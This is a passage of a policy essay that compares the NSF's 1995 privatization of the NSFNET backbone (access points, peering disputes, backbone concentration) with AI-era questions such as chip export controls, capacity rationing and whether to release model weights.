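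The department sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) continued to rely on non-enforcement in guidance it issued on 31 May. The Bureau also warned that an older license requirement still applied to buyers whose parent companies were based in China, wherever the chips were going.

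The NSF had also relaxed its restrictions in practice before it changed its written rules. Informal relaxation lets people act sooner, but the department could start enforcing the rule again, so a company that builds a data center relying on a press release takes a bigger risk than one that connected to NSFNET.

#### Conditional sales to China

The administration also loosened controls on chip sales to China itself, partly in exchange for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold there. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent.

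The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the formal conditions on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a license for such chips. They would now consider each application if the exporter certified, among other things, that:

- the sale would not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users
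- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of its shipments to American customers
- the buyer would screen its own users, including those who connect remotely
- an independent American laboratory would confirm the chips' performance before export

The first two conditions address scarcity. If Nvidia had shipped a million units of a chip to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Officials can check this by counting chips, which is much easier than judging the purpose of network traffic. But the cap applies to each product separately, so the limit for a chip would stop rising once American customers switched to a newer one.

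More supply can satisfy those conditions without removing the security reason for the controls. If Nvidia doubled its production, American customers might have all the chips they wanted, but the Chinese military could still benefit from the ones sent to China. For this reason, an exporter that meets every condition gets a review but isn't guaranteed a license.

A license also did not guarantee that chips would be shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of licenses that the department granted between December 2025 and May 2026, whose entries read "Approved, not shipped". By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite the approvals, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia's newly appointed chair, Harvey Jones,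 said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

#### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import chips may still rent time on them in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, after reports that some chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed might have reached China. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), the department aims to prevent companies from getting around export controls through "remote computing arrangements".

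The rule requires licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick saw a higher risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Data centers must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licenses, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

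The department has a stronger legal position here than it had with Fable 5. Lawyers doubted that using a model remotely was an export, but shipping a chip to Singapore certainly is. The department can attach conditions to that shipment. Enforcement is harder, because a data center has to find out who is really behind a customer, much as an AI company does when it opens an account.

Only a political decision lifts these controls. Supply and payment helped to formally open the Chinese market in January, but the government could still refuse any license, and in November it tightened the rules for other countries. It relied on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to make both changes without first inviting public comment. It did publish the rules, so companies could read the conditions, but it did not publish its June letters to Anthropic.

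### How AI companies ration their capacity

AI companies limit how much even permitted customers can use their models, because a flat monthly fee gives subscribers no reason to economize. When Anthropic announced its weekly limits in July 2025, it said that one customer on a $200-a-month plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

Companies have eased such limits in several ways, including by adding computing capacity. OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers in November 2023 because demand exceeded its capacity. It resumed a month later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked customers for waiting while the company found more chips.

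Other limits depend on how a company divides the chips it already has. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Plus subscribers could send 200 messages a week to the reasoning version. Within about a week, OpenAI raised the limit to 3,000. It could hardly have installed fifteen times as many chips in that time, so it had probably set the first limit too cautiously or moved capacity from other uses.

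That month Altman also published OpenAI's order of priority for computing capacity. Existing paying ChatGPT users came first, then API customers up to the capacity already set aside for them, then free users, and then new API demand. He expected the company's capacity to roughly double in five months, which would have just kept pace with NSFNET's traffic when it was growing 15 percent a month.

A more efficient model can have the same effect as more chips. In November 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of its predecessor's API price and removed the separate caps on subscribers' use of its Opus models. But computing power can become scarce again with the next large model, as it did for subscribers when Anthropic released Fable 5.

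Outsiders cannot easily tell when a shortage of computing power has ended. Merit published statistics on the backbone's traffic, but AI companies rarely say how busy their chips are. A company could therefore keep a limit for commercial reasons and continue to blame a lack of capacity. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could check how much a shortage of computing power had influenced its decision to cut off Windsurf.

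Individual customers can usually pay to get past a usage limit before new supply lets the company lift it for everyone. Many subscribers who reach their limit can buy more use, and business customers pay by the token from the start. Developers can meter use this way because they already know which account sent each request and count the tokens. Academics who have no cloud budget can't pay for more use, so they need a subsidy or a free allocation however many chips the companies install.

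## Closing the backbone in 1995 and what followed

The regional networks reached one another through the NSF's backbone, so the agency could not switch it off before a replacement existed. If it had, a professor in Ohio might have been unable to send a file to a colleague in Texas. The agency therefore spent about two years redesigning the network and another fourteen months moving everyone off the old one.

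### From several paid backbones to one

At first the NSF planned to keep paying for ordinary service rather than leave it to the market. Merit's agreement ran until November 1992, and a year before it ended, the National Science Board approved a plan to replace Merit with more than one company. Wolff (1991) posted the plan to public mailing lists in *NSFNET Backbone services after November, 1992*.

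Researchers wanted a stable network, while companies wanted a fair chance to compete with ANS. The NSF hoped to satisfy both groups by dividing Merit's job. Several companies would supply circuits and switches, work that many firms could now do. A separate organization would maintain the routing database, the record of which path led to which network. An error in it could cut off whole regions, and a company that sold circuits and controlled the database would have an advantage over its rivals. The NSF expected to spend $18 million over three years and to choose the winners by April 1993. In the meantime, the board let the NSF extend Merit's agreement by up to 18 months, at about $10 million a year.

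The design had changed by June 1992, when Wolff (1992) invited comments on a draft in *NSFNET Backbone recompetition*. NSF's *Request For Public Comment* (1992) proposed that the agency pay for only one backbone, a very fast one for research. Commercial companies would carry other traffic without an NSF contract. All these networks would connect at exchanges called network access points, which NSF modeled on the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX) and the federal agencies' own exchanges.

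The NSF received over 200 pages of comments, nearly all from organizations with a stake in the result. Kesan and Shah found only one public-interest group among them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). It asked for rules on interconnection, so that large networks could not shut out small ones. Mitchell Kapor, the CIX's chairman and a founder of the EFF, had suggested in 1991 that the NSF could require interconnection in its contracts, that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could mandate it, or that the companies could sign binding agreements. Milo Medin of NASA wanted explicit performance requirements for the access points and wrote that leaving them out would be "sheer negligence". Educom, which represented university computing, saw no reason for one organization to run both the access points and the routing database.

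The NSF accepted Educom's advice but only part of the other advice it received. In *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers* (1993), it invited separate bids for the access points and the routing work. It dropped the draft's minimum speed of 100 Mbit/s for access points and asked for speeds "commensurate with the speeds of attached networks". It also asked for fair prices but did not require the networks at an access point to exchange traffic with one another.

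Withdrawing from ordinary networking did not save the NSF much money at first. The agency expected to spend about $18 million a year on the new arrangement, including aid to regional networks. Gordon Cook, the independent reporter, had put its earlier costs at about $9 million a year for the backbone and $7 million for the regional networks.

### Access points, routing arbiter and vBNS

A network access point was a switch, or a fast local network, in or around one city. Any network that paid the fee could run a line to it and exchange traffic with the others there. The NSF didn't limit the kind of traffic, so two companies could exchange business data without breaking anyone's use policy. In February 1994 the NSF chose Sprint to run the New York access point, MFS for Washington, Ameritech for Chicago and Pacific Bell for California. The access points were cheap compared with the backbone.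 NSF records list $507,713 for the Chicago and California sites together.

Merit and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute won the award for the routing arbiter. At an access point, each network has to learn which destinations the others can reach. If 12 networks exchange this information in pairs, they need 66 separate arrangements (12 × 11 ÷ 2). The routing arbiter put a computer called a route server at each access point, so that a network could give its information to the server once and get the other networks' information back. Traffic still went directly from one network to the next.

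Merit had also used its old database to enforce the acceptable-use policy. Under the new design, the routing arbiter had to publish its data but no network had to use it, so the NSF gave up its only automatic means of keeping a network out.

The third part was the very high speed Backbone Network Service (vBNS), which MCI won. It linked five supercomputer centers and the access points at 155 Mbit/s, more than three times the speed of the old backbone. NSF expected it to reach 9.6 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) by 1998. Only research and education traffic could use it. MCI could serve other customers over the same equipment if it kept their traffic distinguishable from NSF's, reported on each separately and guaranteed NSF's service. ANS had a similar arrangement earlier, but this time the conditions were public before anyone bid.

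Before 1995, when the chemist in Houston used the supercomputer in San Diego, SESQUINET, the Texas regional network, passed the data to the NSF's backbone. If SESQUINET then bought service from MCI, the data would go from SESQUINET to MCI's commercial network and on to the access point in California. From there, the vBNS could carry it to the supercomputer if the NSF had approved the project for that network. Otherwise, a commercial network such as CERFnet, which had started at the San Diego center, could carry it.

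A Houston bank could send a message to a customer in San Diego over the same commercial route. The message would not cross the vBNS, so nobody would have to ask whether it supported research. The purpose rule still applied, but only on the vBNS, which most traffic never used.

### How regional networks paid their own way

Regional networks now had to pay for the long-distance service that the NSF had given them free. The agency subsidized the fee, but it reduced the subsidy each year and ended it within four years. A regional network could get this money only if it bought service from a provider that connected to all three priority access points, in New York, Chicago and California. The NSF used this condition to make sure that the big providers connected to the exchanges.

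The regional network SURAnet had already prepared for the loss of federal money. Glenn Ricart, who led it, explained how in a webinar hosted by the university networking group Internet2 (2021). SURAnet set the same price for universities and companies of the same size, then gave universities a three-year discount, so they knew from the start what they would pay once it ended. The network was self-supporting by 1993 and had several hundred commercial members when the company BBN bought it in 1994.

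### Missed deadlines

The NSF originally thought it could privatize the network in "18 months or sooner", according to Jane Caviness, a temporary head of its networking division, quoted by Kesan and Shah. The backbone closed 41 months after the board approved the plan.

*Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) gives the most detailed account of the backbone's last year. Harris and Gerich both worked at Merit, where Gerich led the planning of the move. The table lists the main target dates alongside what happened.

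| Step | Target | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| The NSF chooses the new providers | April 1993 | February 1994 |
| Access points open | 15 August 1994 | New York and Washington by autumn 1994; Chicago and California in March 1995 |
| Regional networks leave the backbone | 31 October 1994 | From 1 November 1994 to late April 1995 |
| Merit retires the old routing database | December 1994 | 8 May 1995 |
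| vBNS starts | 1 January 1995 | April 1995 |
| Backbone closes | 30 April 1995 | 30 April 1995 |

Some of the delay came from Ameritech and Pacific Bell's choice of a new type of switch. Engineers doubted that it could handle the load, so both companies installed older equipment as a stopgap. The Washington access point had fewer problems because MFS had been running an exchange there since 1992. It was the first access point to go into full service, although the NSF had not listed Washington among its priority locations.

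Every regional network missed the October deadline. A Missouri network was one day late, and others were as much as three or four months late. Their new providers were slow to install lines, and the regional networks were reluctant to give up a free service that worked. The first network to leave the backbone was Canada's CA*net, whose line supplier had set a date for cutting its connection.

The delay was useful once or twice, when a network had trouble with its new provider and went back to the NSF's backbone while engineers fixed the problem. Merit gradually ended this option. From January 1995, whenever a regional network reported that it was ready, Merit sent ANS an irrevocable 60-day notice to shut down the backbone's equipment at that site. On 28 February Gerich sent notices for 19 locations, all effective on 30 April.

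By mid-April only seven regional networks had left the backbone completely. Others had moved their main traffic but kept the backbone as a backup. If a new provider could not reach a distant college, the traffic would cross the backbone instead, and nobody would notice the fault until the backbone closed. Merit therefore announced that it would cut all remaining connections on 21 April, nine days early. Several networks replied that they would lose all internet access.

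Merit's system then failed before the test could begin. So many networks were changing providers that some of the files used to set up the backbone's equipment had grown too long, and the computer cut them off. Merit had to postpone the shutdown until 25 April. The attempted test had exposed a serious fault while there was time to repair it.

On 30 April, staff at the University of Michigan switched off the remaining equipment at midnight in each time zone. One or two regional operations centers called to ask about it, but "mostly the NSFNET went away silently," an ANS engineer said. ANS kept running its own commercial network.

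### Congestion at the access points

The internet kept working after the closure, but the access points soon became crowded. The highest figures for packet loss come from companies. InterNAP reported that the public access points were losing between 10 and 40 percent of packets, but it sold a service for avoiding those access points and so had a reason to make them look bad. *The Digital Handshake* (Kende 2000), a paper by an FCC official, repeats another company's claim that losses in Washington had once reached 20 percent. *Telecommunications* (GAO 2001), a report by Congress's auditors, cites an unnamed backbone provider's estimate that losses at some access points reached 50 percent at times.

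A computer has to send a lost packet again. If packets fail independently, a file of 100 packets takes an average of 111 transmissions at 10 percent loss (100 ÷ 0.9) and 167 at 40 percent (100 ÷ 0.6). The user would notice more delay than the extra transmissions alone would cause, because TCP/IP software also sends more slowly when it detects losses.

These companies' figures are not independent measurements, and InterNAP's other claims are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. In 1999 it said that about 70 percent of internet transmissions passed through public access points at busy hours, but Kende reported an estimate that 80 percent of traffic had at one point gone through private connections. Still, the providers' behavior supports the general complaint. Of the 17 providers GAO interviewed, 15 used both public and private connections, and slightly more than half of those exchanged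 over 80 percent of their traffic privately. The other two avoided the public access points.

The NSF's 1993 solicitation required access points to keep up with the networks attached to them, so Kesan and Shah are only partly right to blame the NSF for setting no performance requirements. They also blame it for setting no interconnection policy. By 2000, however, the access point Sprint managed fell well short of the solicitation's requirement. Its fastest connection ran at 45 Mbit/s, about 55 times slower than Sprint's 2.5 Gbit/s backbone.

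The NSF could not enforce its requirement for long, because in August 1996, sixteen months after closing the backbone, it announced that it would stop sponsoring the access points. The draft's fixed minimum of 100 Mbit/s would have been easier to check but far too low within a few years.

Kesan and Shah make a stronger case about interconnection. The NSF had no rules to stop a provider from connecting to an access point and then refusing to exchange traffic with another network there. Kende also found this, though he thought the lack of rules did much less harm than Kesan and Shah believed.

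### UUNET's change of terms

At first, most commercial networks exchanged traffic by peering, in which two networks accept traffic for their own customers from each other and neither pays. A peer delivers traffic only to its own customers, so if Alternet peers with Sprint, Sprint will not pass Alternet's packets on to MCI's customers. To reach the whole internet, a network must peer with all the large backbones or pay one of them for transit, which means delivery to any destination.

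In 1997 UUNET, by then one of the largest backbones, announced that it would no longer peer with much smaller networks, which had to pay instead. UUNET argued that these networks and web-hosting companies had been using its lines without building their own.

The argument has some force because a network usually hands a packet to its peer at the nearest place where the two meet. Suppose a customer in New York requests a page from a server in California, and both their networks have lines across the country. The customer's network hands over the request in New York, and the server's network carries it west. The server's network then hands over the page in California, and the customer's network carries it east. Each network pays for one crossing. But if the web-hosting company has only a building in California and meets UUNET only there, UUNET has to carry both the request and the page across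 the country.

But a rule based on size can exclude competitors as well as free riders. A new network needs customers to qualify for peering, but it needs peering to attract them. Kesan and Shah report that Level 3, a well-funded new backbone, could not get the agreements it wanted from the largest companies. Small networks often had to keep their terms secret, so they could not find out whether others got a better price. Large backbones could also end an agreement at short notice.

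### Whether five backbones were too few

By 2000, five companies controlled 80 percent of the backbone market: MCI WorldCom, Genuity, AT&T, Sprint and Cable & Wireless. Kesan and Shah cite this figure from Forbes as evidence that competition had failed. They add that UUNET charged $875 per megabit, twice what smaller backbones charged, and that no company had joined the top group in five years except by buying one already in it.

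The 80 percent figure doesn't establish how concentrated the market was, because concentration also depends on how the five companies divided that share. One common measure adds the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If the five had 16 percent each, they would contribute 1,280 points (5 × 16²), which American merger guidelines then treated as moderate concentration. If one had 40 percent and the other four had 10 percent each, they would contribute 2,000 (40² + 4 × 10²), which the guidelines called high. The figure should also be compared with the earlier arrangement, since most university traffic crossed a single backbone when the NSF began planning the change.

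UUNET's higher price is also ambiguous, because its customers avoided the crowded access points and so got a better service. Kesan and Shah accept that some price difference was fair but think this one was excessive.

The economist Shane Greenstein took a more favorable view, writing in 1999 that the "NSF got it right, but they also got quite lucky". Kesan and Shah, who quote this remark, object that he had studied the thousands of small companies that sold internet access to the public, not the few large backbones that supplied them. They could both be right, since a household might choose among a dozen access companies that all depended on the same five backbones. Milgrom, Mitchell and Srinagesh argue in *Competitive Effects of Internet Peering Policies* (2000) that a market with relatively few core providers can be fairly efficient.

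#### Kende's argument for leaving the market alone

Kende explained why backbone companies might connect with one another even if no law required it. Customers want to reach the whole internet, so a backbone that refuses connections makes its own service worse. Suppose five backbones each have a fifth of all customers, and one stops exchanging traffic with the other four. Its customers can then reach only 20 percent of the internet, while the other four's customers can still reach 80 percent.

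The result is different if one backbone is dominant. Suppose it has 70 percent of customers and cuts off a rival with 10 percent. The dominant company's customers lose access to a tenth of the internet, but the rival's lose access to seven-tenths. The dominant company can therefore demand high fees by threatening to disconnect rivals. Kende accepted that regulation might become necessary if such a company emerged, but thought market forces and competition law could prevent it.

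Governments had already intervened to prevent this. When WorldCom, which owned UUNET, bought MCI in 1998, American and European authorities feared that the combined company would control up to 70 percent of the internet. They made MCI sell its internet business, which Cable & Wireless bought. In 2000 European regulators opposed a merger between MCI WorldCom and Sprint, and the companies abandoned the deal. Kende's favorable conclusion therefore depended on a market that regulators had kept from becoming more concentrated.

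Kesan and Shah complain that Kende assumed competition without proving it. His argument is weaker for a small newcomer facing five large backbones than for one large backbone facing another, because none of the five loses much by refusing to peer with the newcomer. The newcomer is protected only if the five compete to sell it transit, and the real dispute was over whether they did.

#### Later evidence on prices and entry

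GAO found in 2001 that no public data existed to measure competition among backbone providers precisely. Companies that bought backbone service said that prices had fallen in recent years and that they could negotiate better terms. Their ability to negotiate is stronger evidence of competition than the lower prices, since a buyer with no other supplier can't bargain. Prices might have fallen even under a monopoly, because equipment was getting cheaper and a monopolist might have passed on some of the savings.

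Buyers described one obstacle to changing providers. Many had received their internet addresses from a backbone company and would have had to renumber their whole networks if they left. Six years after the handover, the government did not know enough to say with confidence how the market it had created was working, and GAO recommended that the FCC consider whether it was collecting enough information about that market.

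The top companies did not keep their positions. MCI WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Kende (2015), in *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, observed that Sprint was the only one of the largest backbones of 1995 to survive in its original form. The others had merged or declined, and newcomers had replaced them. Specialized networks for video and other content had also become important. Kesan and Shah's fear that a few companies could keep everyone else out permanently was therefore mistaken, although the competition that existed by 2015 did not help small networks that had paid too much in 1998.

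The number of internet users rose from 16 million in 1995 to probably over 3 billion in 2015. The NSF's redesign was not the only cause of this growth, because the web was already spreading when the backbone closed. Kende himself thought it impossible to know what would have happened if the NSF had kept the backbone open.

### What can be reversed

The NSF had influenced networks mainly by providing a free backbone and, while companies were competing to run the access points, by offering them awards. It gave up this influence in stages, first closing the backbone, then ending its sponsorship of the access points, letting its aid to regional networks run out, and ending its funding of the routing arbiter in March 1998. When small networks objected to UUNET's new terms in 1997, the NSF had almost no support left to withhold.

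Other parts of the government still had some power, but it was harder to use. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC until 1997, tried to get the large backbones to discuss peering, but none would. Competition authorities could block a merger, but a company that refuses to peer for free may not be breaking any law. The NSF could in theory have built another backbone, though this would have taken years and a lot of money.

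An AI developer that sells access through an API can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It is therefore reasonable to open access to a model while some doubts remain, as long as the developer would notice a problem before it did grave harm. But after withdrawing a model, the developer cannot recover an attack program that someone has already written with it, or the answers that a rival has already collected to train its own model.

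A developer that publishes a model's weights has less power afterwards than the NSF had after 1995. Governments could still regulate backbone companies, which owned visible equipment and had customers. A court can order a website to remove a model's file, but the order does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Any condition that matters must therefore apply before the weights are public. OpenAI followed this approach in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and found that it still stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level. Similarly, the NSF could have made interconnection a condition of its awards in 1994, when Sprint and MCI wanted them, but by 1996 it could only have asked the companies to interconnect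 voluntarily.

There are also good reasons to give up control. Companies could invest in commercial backbones with more confidence because the NSF could not easily return with a free one. Similarly, a hospital that downloads a model knows, unlike an API customer, that the developer can't change it, raise its price or withdraw it. The regional networks knew more than a year ahead that the backbone would close and could go back to it if their new service failed, whereas Windsurf had much less warning when Anthropic cut its access to Claude.

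### Restrictions on the newest network

When the NSF closed the old backbone, it kept a similar purpose rule for the vBNS, which at first served only a select group of researchers who needed very fast connections. By 1998 the network linked more than 100 universities and research institutions. In June 1999 MCI WorldCom also began admitting organizations that the NSF had not approved.

By then the vBNS was losing its lead. It got its first 2.5 Gbit/s link in February 1999, and by 2000 Sprint's commercial backbone ran at the same speed. Businesses not allowed to use the research network could buy comparable long-distance capacity elsewhere.

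AI companies sometimes treat their models in a similar way. OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download two days before it introduced GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not release. Later that month, Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, while continuing to sell access to the newer Grok 4. Companies may never release some other models in any form.

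If a company opened each model one year after introducing it, the public would get better models every year, but the newest one would always be closed. Whether the company restricts its best model would have the same answer every year, so it is more useful to ask how long the delay is and whether it is growing. The delay on the vBNS was short because the NSF did not prevent anyone else from building a fast network. An AI developer can't stop its rivals from training strong models either, but it can hold back its own model for as long as it likes.

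The comparison fails for dangerous models. Once faster networks existed, the NSF had no reason to protect the old one, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its developer introduces a better one. Age is a good reason to open a model that the developer restricted to save computing power or protect sales. If the developer restricted it because of a hazard, people must first fix the weaknesses it could exploit. The developer must also retest the old model before publishing it, since an attacker may be able to combine it with tools that did not exist when it was trained.
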